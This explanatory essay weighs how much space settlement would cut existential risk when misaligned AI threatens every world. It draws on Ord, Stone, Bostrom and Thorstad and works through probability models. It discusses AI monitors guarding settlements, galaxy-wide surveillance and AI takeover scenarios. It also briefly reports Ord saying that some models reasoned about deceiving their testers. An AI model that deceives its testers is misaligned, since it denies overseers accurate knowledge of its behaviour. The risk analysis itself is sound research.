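Ord's model assumes that what happens on one world gives no information about the others. A thousand independent worlds, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per century of destroying everyone, face a total risk of 63% per century. If the worlds all had the same laws and ran the same AI systems, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the total could be close to 0.1%, the risk from one world. If they formed ten groups that differed from one another but were each uniform, the total would be about 1%. Stone accepts this point, writing that if every star system ran the same program, the probability of a galaxy-wide disaster would be very close to either zero or one.

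But worlds that share a program also share its flaws, and Stone warns that a virus in shared infrastructure could cripple worlds that were too similar. Settlements would be safest if they shared well-tested rules for controlling AI but differed in their food, climate, industry and other software. This would be hard to arrange, because worlds that live differently will probably come to govern themselves differently too.

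Ord doubts that doubling the population of a well-governed star system would double its chance of triggering vacuum collapse, because the whole system could decide to prioritise avoiding that risk. But he thinks doubling the number of independently governed systems might double the chance, since any one of them could decide otherwise.

For the next few decades, the danger may depend more on the number of AI developers than on the number of worlds. Several companies on Earth are already trying to build superintelligence, and a Mars town that imported all its chips would add very little to the danger. But if governments on Earth agreed to restrict advanced AI and a settlement with its own chip factories refused, that settlement could add more danger than its size suggests. Using isolated outposts to test AI, as Garrett suggests, would also add to the danger if the effects of a failed test could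 spread beyond the outpost.

Another objection is that people do not know *g* and would learn about it by surviving. A commenter on Stone's post compares this to tossing a coin that might have heads on both sides. Each time it lands heads, it becomes more likely that the coin has no tails. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that no world can destroy the others and that each world has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so per century. If ten worlds then survived for 10,000 years, the probability of the second hypothesis would fall from 50% to about 27%, and after 50,000 years to below 1%.

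Stone agrees that long survival would be reassuring, but he asks how a civilisation could tell a coin that always lands heads from one that lands heads 99.9999999% of the time. People would have to let about a billion world-centuries pass to find out whether *g* is zero or one in a billion. If it was one in a billion, they would have about a 63% chance of destroying everything in the meantime. Survival also seems weaker as evidence because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. It would therefore be better to learn from lesser failures, such as an AI that took over one settlement but failed to take the next.

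### A first superintelligence and its guards

A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objects that people would almost certainly build a superintelligence long before they had an interstellar civilisation. The commenter argues that it would control the physical world wherever people settled, so nobody there could run a dangerous experiment. Stone answers that the important moment is the launch of the first mission to another star, since that could begin an unstoppable expansion. He thinks a less powerful AI might speed up technology enough for people to launch that mission before superintelligence arrives.

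That is possible, but the interval would probably be short. Stone cites a forecast on the prediction website Metaculus that gives a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission and a 25% chance of one by 2116. Even Garrett's estimate for superintelligence, a few decades, is much sooner. Stone accepts that faster ships could almost certainly catch up with an early mission, though its passengers might refuse to be governed by an AI. He would still prefer to avoid interstellar travel until people have solved these problems, but describes this as "more of a personal preference than a strong opinion".

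More settlements add most to the risk if nobody has built a superintelligence yet, or if some worlds remain outside the control of an aligned one. If the first superintelligence is misaligned and can reach every world, later AIs add little to the danger it already poses. If it is aligned and can govern every world, it might prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival.

As with vacuum decay, the guards could travel with the settlers. Lukas, another commenter, suggests using AI monitors this way. He expects people to have very capable AI, and plenty of time to work out such solutions, before interstellar settlement begins. He adds the condition "If we solve alignment."

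Monitors would replace many separate risks with a shared one. Suppose that, in any century, they prevented 99.9% of galaxy-wide disasters but had a chance *s* of turning against their settlements everywhere because of a common flaw. If each of a thousand worlds had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing such a disaster, the galaxy-wide risk would be 63% without monitors and about 0.1% plus *s* with them. The monitors would be worth having even if *s* were 10%. With only three worlds, the risk without monitors would be 0.3%, so they would help only if *s* were below about 0.3%, and a small civilisation could reasonably refuse them.

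### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Stone's argument extends a pattern that Bostrom (2019) described for a single planet in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial (white) or mixed (grey), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In any large population, a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would use it whatever happened to them as a result.

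Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, a threshold far short of extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

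In a note, he says that if many actors can each take an action alone, and each has some independent chance of doing so, the probability that at least one of them acts approaches 1 as their number grows. Stone applies this principle to star systems. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog has named the extension to space the "vulnerable universe hypothesis".

Distance would make policing much harder, because a government in another star system would learn about a forbidden AI project years late, and its order to stop would take years more to arrive.

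Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of would-be destroyers would help much. Halving it might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows to within several factors of ten how destructive such a weapon would be. By the same reasoning, a limit on the number of settlements would have to be drastic to make much difference. Suppose *g* could be anything from one in a trillion to one, with every factor of ten in between equally likely. A million worlds would then have about a 52% chance per century of a galaxy-wide disaster, half a million about 50%, and six about 9%.

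### What it would take to police every world

Bostrom's general remedies are extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system could cover everyone on Earth for less than 1% of the world's economic output.

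Safeguards against dangerous AI would have to cover every settlement. Bostrom compares a state that refused the necessary safeguards, even out of respect for its citizens' privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. A single settlement that had left to be free of its neighbours would pose the same problem on a galactic scale. The hermit communities that might survive a hostile signal because they refuse all contact would be among the hardest places to inspect.

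Bostrom acknowledges serious dangers in his remedies. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or allow an intolerant majority to impose its views on everyone. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if people with a bad ideology took it over, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a surveillance system that officials rarely used would be dangerous, since later rulers could use it fully. He suggests reducing this danger by requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can see the information, and by revealing only what a particular decision requires. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

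Those dangers would be greater for a government that ruled every settlement. Stone lists six requirements for a system that could prevent galaxy-wide disasters. It would have to spread with settlers or ahead of them, be impossible to overthrow or evade, know every way to cause such a disaster, watch for all of them, and be able to stop anyone who tried one. It would also have to find any alien civilisations and bring them into the system. Stone says three of these requirements "basically describe God", and he concedes that the proposal sounds authoritarian.

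People would have no way to correct a system that they could not overthrow. A tyranny that lasted forever would be an existential catastrophe, so a galactic government with a 5% chance of becoming one would be worth having only if it prevented more than a 5% risk of other existential catastrophes. Stone is especially worried about rulers who would cause enormous suffering, which he considers worse than extinction. He suggests that the system might need a back door so that people could end everything if it failed to prevent such suffering.

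### Limiting power, divergence or numbers

In 2026 Stone looked for less demanding remedies. He argues that a galaxy-wide disaster becomes inevitable when space contains many actors, each is powerful enough to cause one, and they act independently on different values. Removing any of these conditions would reduce the danger, but he wants to do so without giving up most of the universe's resources or people's freedom to choose their own goals.

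To limit power, Stone suggests capping the energy and matter any civilisation could own below the amount needed to cause a galaxy-wide disaster. A stronger enforcer could uphold the cap, or neighbouring civilisations could unite against anyone who broke it. But several civilisations might pool their shares, and the enforcer could become corrupt or cause the disaster itself. Stone borrows a milder proposal from Jacob Watts, a commenter on his first post, for a distributed AI system that would look only for signs of a galaxy-wide danger, immediately delete everything else it saw, and alert others, but have little power of its own.

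A cap on resources might prevent disasters that require a star's energy, as vacuum decay might. It would do much less against a misaligned AI, which could launch a small self-replicating probe with a few days' output from one power station. Any cap low enough to prevent that would leave a settlement without the resources to run a modern city. Stone acknowledges that the plan works only if self-replicating spacecraft are not a threat. It would be better to use Watts's system to watch for projects that could produce a superintelligence, if such projects looked different from ordinary computing.

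Settlements could limit divergence by all following the same plan and receiving updates from a central authority as people discovered new dangers. But this would bring back the single point of failure, since whoever captured that authority could send a harmful update to everyone. Stone also considers moving civilisations apart until the expansion of space separated them, but moving entire star systems would take an enormous share of their resources.

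He thinks the strongest reason for optimism may be that advanced civilisations could come to agree about what matters, or at least that no one should risk everyone's destruction. Such agreement would help more against deliberate attacks than against AI, because people who wanted to protect the galaxy could still build a superintelligence that did not share that goal.

A civilisation could limit the number of independent societies and still expand, by sending machines to collect energy and materials from distant stars. Ord suggests settlements where people live happily with fairly simple technology, or in virtual worlds from which they cannot affect anything outside. If the restrictions held, neither kind of settlement could build a superintelligence that escaped. But settlements with simple technology would have little defence against an AI from elsewhere, and the machines running the virtual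 worlds would need to be safe.

These limits would not protect people from aliens, whose numbers and behaviour people could not control. Stone points out that if other civilisations were already expanding, a small and cautious one might have no influence over how they managed the danger. He does not choose among his proposals and thinks that any plan made now is very likely to be bad. He thinks the most practical work now is AI alignment and general efforts to put the world in a better position to choose its future. A reliable method of alignment would lower *g* on every world that adopted it, so it would become more valuable as people settled more worlds.

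## What multiplanetary security is worth if AI risk is shared

A self-sufficient settlement might protect humanity well from a pandemic and poorly from a misaligned superintelligence. Its value therefore depends on how large each danger is, as well as on how much settlement would reduce it. Suppose danger *i* has a chance *rᵢ* of causing an existential catastrophe over some period, and settlement would avert a fraction *sᵢ* of that chance. The total risk removed is roughly

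*B* = *r₁s₁* + *r₂s₂* + … + *rₙsₙ*

Settlement would avert nearly all of the risk from asteroids, for example, but that risk is tiny. AI may be a large risk that settlement would barely reduce.

### A worked example with Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six, and of one from misaligned AI at one in ten. He gave one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and one in 10,000 for all natural dangers together. *Critical review of The Precipice* puts the total at roughly 17 percentage points, about ten of them from AI. Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude".

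These estimates date from 2020. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of them had changed much. He thought that climate risk had fallen, partly because the worst emissions path now looks unlikely, and that nuclear risk had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. He called the developments in AI mixed. Language models had absorbed a lot about human values and were not inherently agents, and governments had begun to act, but the largest technology companies had started to race each other.

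In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview, he said the case for AI risk was "certainly less speculative now" than when he wrote the book. Newer training methods had made the models behave more like agents again, and some had reasoned about how to deceive their testers. In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026) that AI with general human-level abilities could easily be more than a decade away, and that runaway self-improvement was credible but probably would not happen.

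On the 2020 figures, dangers other than AI make up about 6.7 of the 16.7 points. If settlement averted 80% of those and none of the AI risk, it would remove about 5.3 points. The table shows how the result changes if settlement also averts some of the AI risk.

| Fraction of AI risk averted | Points removed | Risk that remains | Share of total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 11.3% | 32% |
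| 10% | 6.3 | 10.3% | 38% |
| 30% | 8.3 | 8.3% | 50% |

Settling space reduces the AI risk only if three conditions hold. The settlement must be self-sufficient before the takeover, it must then survive, and its people must keep enough of humanity's potential that the outcome is not still an existential catastrophe. If these conditions have probabilities of 40%, 50% and 50%, each given the ones before, settlement averts only 10% of the AI risk. To avert 30%, each condition would need a probability of about two in three.

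Timing also affects how much a settlement reduces the other dangers. If it could survive without Earth for only the last 40 of the hundred years, and those dangers were spread evenly over the century, it would remove 2.1 points instead of 5.3. The 80% is therefore generous, because even on Musk's dates no such settlement will exist for decades.

### When the estimates of AI risk differ

Ord's one in ten is near the middle of a wide range of estimates. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports a study of 89 other experts and "superforecasters", who have better than average records of prediction.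 This group gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by the end of the century.

Some figures that people compare with these are about smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. Most of humanity would survive such a disaster even without a settlement on Mars, so it belongs in the formula only to the extent that it might lead to something worse.

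If settlement averts none of the AI risk and the other dangers stay at 6.7 percentage points, settlement removes about 76% of the total risk when AI risk is 0.38%, and about 17% when AI risk is 25%. People who disagree about whether settlement is a good answer to existential risk may therefore agree about what it can do and disagree only about how large the AI risk is.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody should base policy on such numbers, because they do not come from any validated method. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, listeners would ask for their evidence, and the essay argues that AI forecasts should be treated the same way. This is a fair criticism of the formula's inputs, and multiplying guesses together does not improve them. But the formula still helps show which guesses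 matter. For instance, the 5.3 points in the first row of the table do not depend on Ord's figure for AI, so a reader who thinks that figure is worthless can still use them.

That independence is only approximate, because humanity can be destroyed only once. A settlement that saves people from a pandemic does no lasting good if AI kills them later in the century, so protection from other dangers is worth less when AI risk is higher. Suppose the other dangers together have a 7.4% chance of causing a catastrophe. Combined with a 10% risk from AI, that gives Ord's total of one in six. Settlement then lowers the total risk by 5.3 percentage points if AI risk is 10%, but by only 4.4 if it is 25% and 3.0 if it is 50%.

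### Why the long run matters more

The same effect is much stronger over many centuries. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines it with a model that he extends from work by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the simplest version, every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and every catastrophe is extinction. The expected value of the future is then

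*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

We can apply this to Ord's figures if we assume that they hold for every century, though Ord himself does not assume this. The table also assumes that each remedy is in place from the start.

| What people achieve | Risk per century | Expected further centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 16.7% | 5 |
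| Settlement that averts 80% of the non-AI risk | 11.3% | 7.8 |
| An end to AI risk, without settlement | 6.7% | 14 |
| Both | 1.3% | 74 |

Settlement lengthens the future by fewer than three centuries while AI remains dangerous, but by 60 centuries once AI is safe. The gains differ so much because the length of the future depends on the remaining risk. Removing a third of the danger makes the future about half again as long, while removing nearly all of it makes the future many times longer. Anyone who values settlement mainly for the sake of the far future therefore has a strong reason to want AI risk solved as well.

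Thorstad's main interest is the value of preventing extinction now. Suppose an action reduces this century's risk *r* by a fraction *f* and doesn't change the risk in later centuries. It prevents extinction with probability *fr*. Surviving this century is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for later centuries, or *v*/*r* in total. Multiplying this by *fr* gives *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk started at 20% or 2%. That is a great deal, but far less than the astronomical value many philosophers claim for it.

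Settlement could also raise the stakes by making later centuries more valuable. *High risk, low reward*, the later journal version of Thorstad's paper, considers a civilisation that spreads at a steady speed in all directions, so that its value grows with the cube of time. Even with this growth, reducing risk now is worth far more if risk is low than if it is high. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 present centuries if risk stays at 20% per century, and more than 73,000 if it stays at 2%. Thorstad urges caution about assuming such growth, since demographers expect the population to shrink and few societies would devote themselves to expansion for so long. Delay would also lower the value considerably.

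The way to combine high risk today with an astronomically valuable future is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then, if humanity survives, drops to a much lower level *q*. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* becomes

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

The first part is never more than *fv*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future, so it can be enormous. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for a 10% cut in this century's risk when *r* is 20%.

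| Later risk per century (*q*) | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value is astronomical only if the danger passes soon and very little risk remains afterwards. Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16. He compares a long time of perils to having a 20% chance of dying every day for a year. Someone in that position should probably make the most of the time they have left.

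### Whether settlement could end the time of perils

Thorstad considers three reasons why risk might fall: people could become wiser, richer societies could spend more on safety, or humanity could spread to other worlds. According to Thorstad, the astronomer Milan Ćirković has argued at length that settling space is the only viable prospect for long-term survival. Carl Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation was obliged to become spacefaring.

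Thorstad accepts that settlement would protect people well from natural disasters. But Ord puts natural risk at one in 10,000 and total risk at one in six, so eliminating natural risk would remove less than a thousandth of the danger. Climate change adds little more. Most of Ord's total comes from engineered pandemics and AI, and Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence in control of Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He also thinks a group able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to other planets.

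He seems too pessimistic about pandemics, since a settlement could quarantine new arrivals and turn ships away. Ord attributes about three of the 17 points to engineered pandemics, so this exception is substantial. But the ten points from AI would remain, and a fall from 17 to 11 per century is far smaller than the drop the hypothesis needs.

Ćirković answers that, in the more distant future, a civilisation spread over many light-years might have years to prepare for a disaster approaching from another star, if nothing can travel faster than light. Thorstad replies that this protection is many millennia away. At a 20% risk per century, humanity would have about an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 70,000 of lasting five thousand.

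*Space settlement and the time of perils* disputes that conclusion, because a few surviving worlds could be enough for a long future. Rendall also objects that Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage the risks. Rendall thinks this puts "a big asterisk" on the argument. Rendall's other objection is that the model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, even though a conqueror that kept its victims alive could cause astronomical suffering.

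The point about a few survivors helps only if at least one world survives every century for as long as the future is supposed to last. A 1% chance per century of losing all of them limits that future to about 99 centuries on average. Still, the uncertainty favours Rendall. Suppose the later risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% per century. In Thorstad's model with two perilous centuries, the 10% cut in risk is worth 1.6 centuries at the higher risk and 160 at the lower, so its expected value is about 81 centuries. Averaging the two risks first, to about 0.5%, would give a value of only about three centuries. A modest chance that settlement could make humanity very safe may therefore be worth much more than the certainty of making it slightly safer.

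Torres and Deudney argue that expansion would make humanity less safe by creating new dangers, above all war between worlds that no common government could keep at peace. Rendall replies that distant worlds would have little to fight about. Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war, presumably because they hardly interact, and geographical barriers may have helped to keep South America relatively peaceful. But he acknowledges that settlers might spread wild animals to new planets and greatly increase suffering in nature, and that if most settlements became dystopias, the outcome could be bad even if some did very well.

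To include the danger of war in the valuation, we would subtract any risk the settlements add. In the worked example, expansion makes humanity safer this century only if it adds less than 5.3 points of risk. The first few settlements would probably meet that condition, since a handful of worlds is safer than one even in Ord's model of galaxy-wide accidents, but thousands of independent worlds might not. Suffering has to be judged separately, because a valuation that counts only existential risk ignores it unless it amounts to an existential catastrophe.

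### The squeeze between safe and unsafe AI

An aligned superintelligence could probably protect everyone from pandemics, wars and rival AIs, in which case a backup on Mars would add little. A misaligned one might destroy Mars along with Earth. If these were the only two possible futures, settling space would have almost no value as insurance.

Many futures lie in between. AI might remain a powerful tool that people can use as a weapon, without taking control or protecting anyone. It might take a century to surpass humans, leaving time for other disasters. A misaligned AI might break down after killing the people who maintained it, or never leave Earth. Even an aligned AI might obey one country and be unable to stop a war with another. Ord's remarks to Wiblin are a reason to give the slower futures more weight than if AI were certain to surpass humans within a few years.

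Suppose there is a 60% chance that an aligned AI makes everyone safe, a 15% chance that a misaligned one destroys every settlement, and a 25% chance of something in between. If settlement cuts the risk by 12 points in the in-between futures and does nothing in the others, it is worth 3 points overall. Halving the chance of the in-between futures would halve that value, but the value would fall to zero only for someone who is sure that AI will either make everyone safe or destroy every settlement.

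A commenter under *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that people should not be discouraged by the possibility that AI or vacuum decay will always be able to destroy all life. If that is true, no plan can make a difference. People who want the best expected outcome should therefore plan for the cases in which they could still make civilisation stable.

This reasoning is sound when nothing can help. If two plans lead to the same result in some future, that future gives no reason to prefer either. But there may be futures in which settlement fails and something else would have worked. Suppose settlement would remove 6 points of risk if some worlds could escape a misaligned AI and none if they could not, while AI safety work would remove 4 points either way. If the two cases are equally likely, settlement would remove 3 points on average, compared with 4 for AI safety work. A person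 who considered only the futures in which settlement works would wrongly choose settlement.

Plans can also help people alive today even when the far future is hopeless. Stone, commenting on the same post, said that if galaxy-wide risks were real and nobody could solve them, longtermism would be "pretty much bust" and people should work to save animals from factory farming instead. The commenter is right to ignore hopeless futures when comparing ways to protect the far future, but those futures still matter when choosing between protecting the far future and helping someone now.

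### Calculators for the multiplanetary stage

The commenter who made the argument about hopeless futures has also built two calculators for estimating how much security other worlds would add. Both divide the future into stages, starting with the present "time of perils", in which civilisation is able to destroy itself and confined to one planet. From there it could go extinct, fall back to an industrial or preindustrial state and perhaps recover, or reach a multiplanetary stage with at least two self-sufficient settlements. The calculators treat the next stage, interstellar civilisation, as secure.

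Users enter the chance of moving from each stage to the others, and the calculators work out the chance of eventually reaching the interstellar stage. In the more detailed version, which has about 65 required settings, extra settlements make extinction less likely. A multiplanetary civilisation can also lose settlements one at a time and rebuild them. The table shows some early results. The estimate in the last row is from David Denkenberger, a co-founder of the disaster-resilience organisation ALLFED.

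| Estimate | Chance of becoming interstellar from today | Chance from the multiplanetary stage | Gain, as a share of what extinction would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calculator | 52% | 78% | 50% |
| Detailed calculator, pessimistic | 38% | 57% | 50% |
| Detailed calculator, optimistic | 70% | 72% | 3% |
| Detailed calculator, Denkenberger | 62% | 73% | 16% |

In the pessimistic case, becoming multiplanetary does half as much good as avoiding certain extinction. In the optimistic case it does almost no good, because civilisation would probably recover from its setbacks and reach the stars anyway. The developer thinks the pessimistic case is closer to the truth, but admits that the inputs are guesses and warns against taking any single result too seriously.

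The first release left out AI as a separate danger, which limits what we can learn from these results about a shared risk. The developer explains that nuclear and biological weapons threaten civilisation continually, while advanced AI would probably lead quickly to extinction, lasting security, or business as usual with a powerful new tool. A later version might therefore divide every stage into periods before and after advanced AI.

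That distinction makes a large difference to the value of settlement. Suppose humanity faces AI risk only once, with a 10% chance of losing everything whether or not it has settled other worlds. Every probability in the table then falls by a tenth of its value, so the pessimistic case becomes 34% from today and 51% from the multiplanetary stage. Reaching that stage would still gain half as much as extinction today would lose. If AI instead remained able to destroy any number of worlds forever, it would eventually destroy civilisation, and there would be no secure stage. The developer accepts that both the calculators and longtermism would then be irrelevant.

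### Refuges on Earth and AI safety work

In *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, published by Practical Ethics, Anders Sandberg defended Musk's plans against The Economist, which had dismissed Musk's fear of extinction. Sandberg thought that settling a second world would at least halve the risk from disasters that strike only one. He accepted that a malevolent AI was unlikely to spare either world, but thought the reduction in other risks was well worth having. Some of the benefits of settlement may, however, be available much closer to Earth.

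He was less sure that space was the best way to achieve it. Refuges on Earth would protect against some of the same threats at a small fraction of the cost. Mars has the advantage of isolation, since the journey acts as a quarantine, the communication delay limits the spread of dangerous information, and an attacker would need interplanetary weapons. Sandberg noted that the Moon would have nearly the same advantages. He also pointed out that a refuge can help against dangers nobody has thought of, while most other precautions work only against the dangers they were designed for.

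Refuges on Earth would reduce the added benefit of settling space. If they averted half of the non-AI risk in the worked example and settlement raised the total to 80%, settlement would account for only 2 of the 5.3 points of risk averted. A commenter on Practical Ethics goes further and argues that even after a nuclear war and a pandemic, Earth would be a paradise compared with Mars. Anyone able to kill the people in every bunker and submarine could also send a few warheads to a Mars colony. The reply in the discussion is that sealed, self-sufficient habitats would make excellent refuges on Earth too, and that settling space may be an easier way to justify developing them. Another commenter notes that nobody has built a self-supporting colony even in Antarctica, which is far less hostile than Mars.

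Neither a bunker on Earth nor a sealed habitat on Mars would help much against an AI that tried to use the whole solar system as raw material. Both could protect people from an AI that damaged Earth's atmosphere and then did nothing more to the planet. Mars would be safer than the bunker if the AI searched or dug up Earth but never left it. This advantage is real, but it applies to only some of the ways an AI might behave.

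The developer of the calculators thinks settlement is more robust than these alternatives. Over more than a century, somebody could overthrow the institutions that keep the peace, and AI safety mechanisms might fail because their designers understand so little about the systems they are trying to control. A population spread over many worlds would be harder to kill whatever went wrong. This is a good argument for settlement as a defence against unknown dangers, but a weaker one for choosing settlement over AI safety, because if those safety mechanisms failed, the AI might reach every world.

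On Ord's figures, AI safety work that cut AI risk by a little over half would remove as much risk this century as the settlement in the worked example. Which is better value depends on costs that nobody knows well. If a self-sufficient settlement cost a trillion dollars, it would remove one percentage point of risk for every $190 billion spent. AI safety work would be better value if the same $190 billion could bring AI risk from 10% to below 9%. AI safety work could also begin to help before anyone had built a city on Mars, and it would protect the billions of people who will still live on Earth, nearly all of whom might die even if a settlement saved humanity from extinction.

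The comparison assumes that the same money could go to either settling space or reducing AI risk, which may not be true. Sandberg noted that people also value space for science, profit and freedom of action, and that its costs come partly from a different "account" than spending on risk. An investor who wants rockets to launch satellites might not fund AI researchers instead if Musk abandoned Mars. But a government deciding how to spend an extra billion dollars on preventing extinction does face that choice, and on Ord's figures it should look first at the ten percentage points of risk that come from AI.
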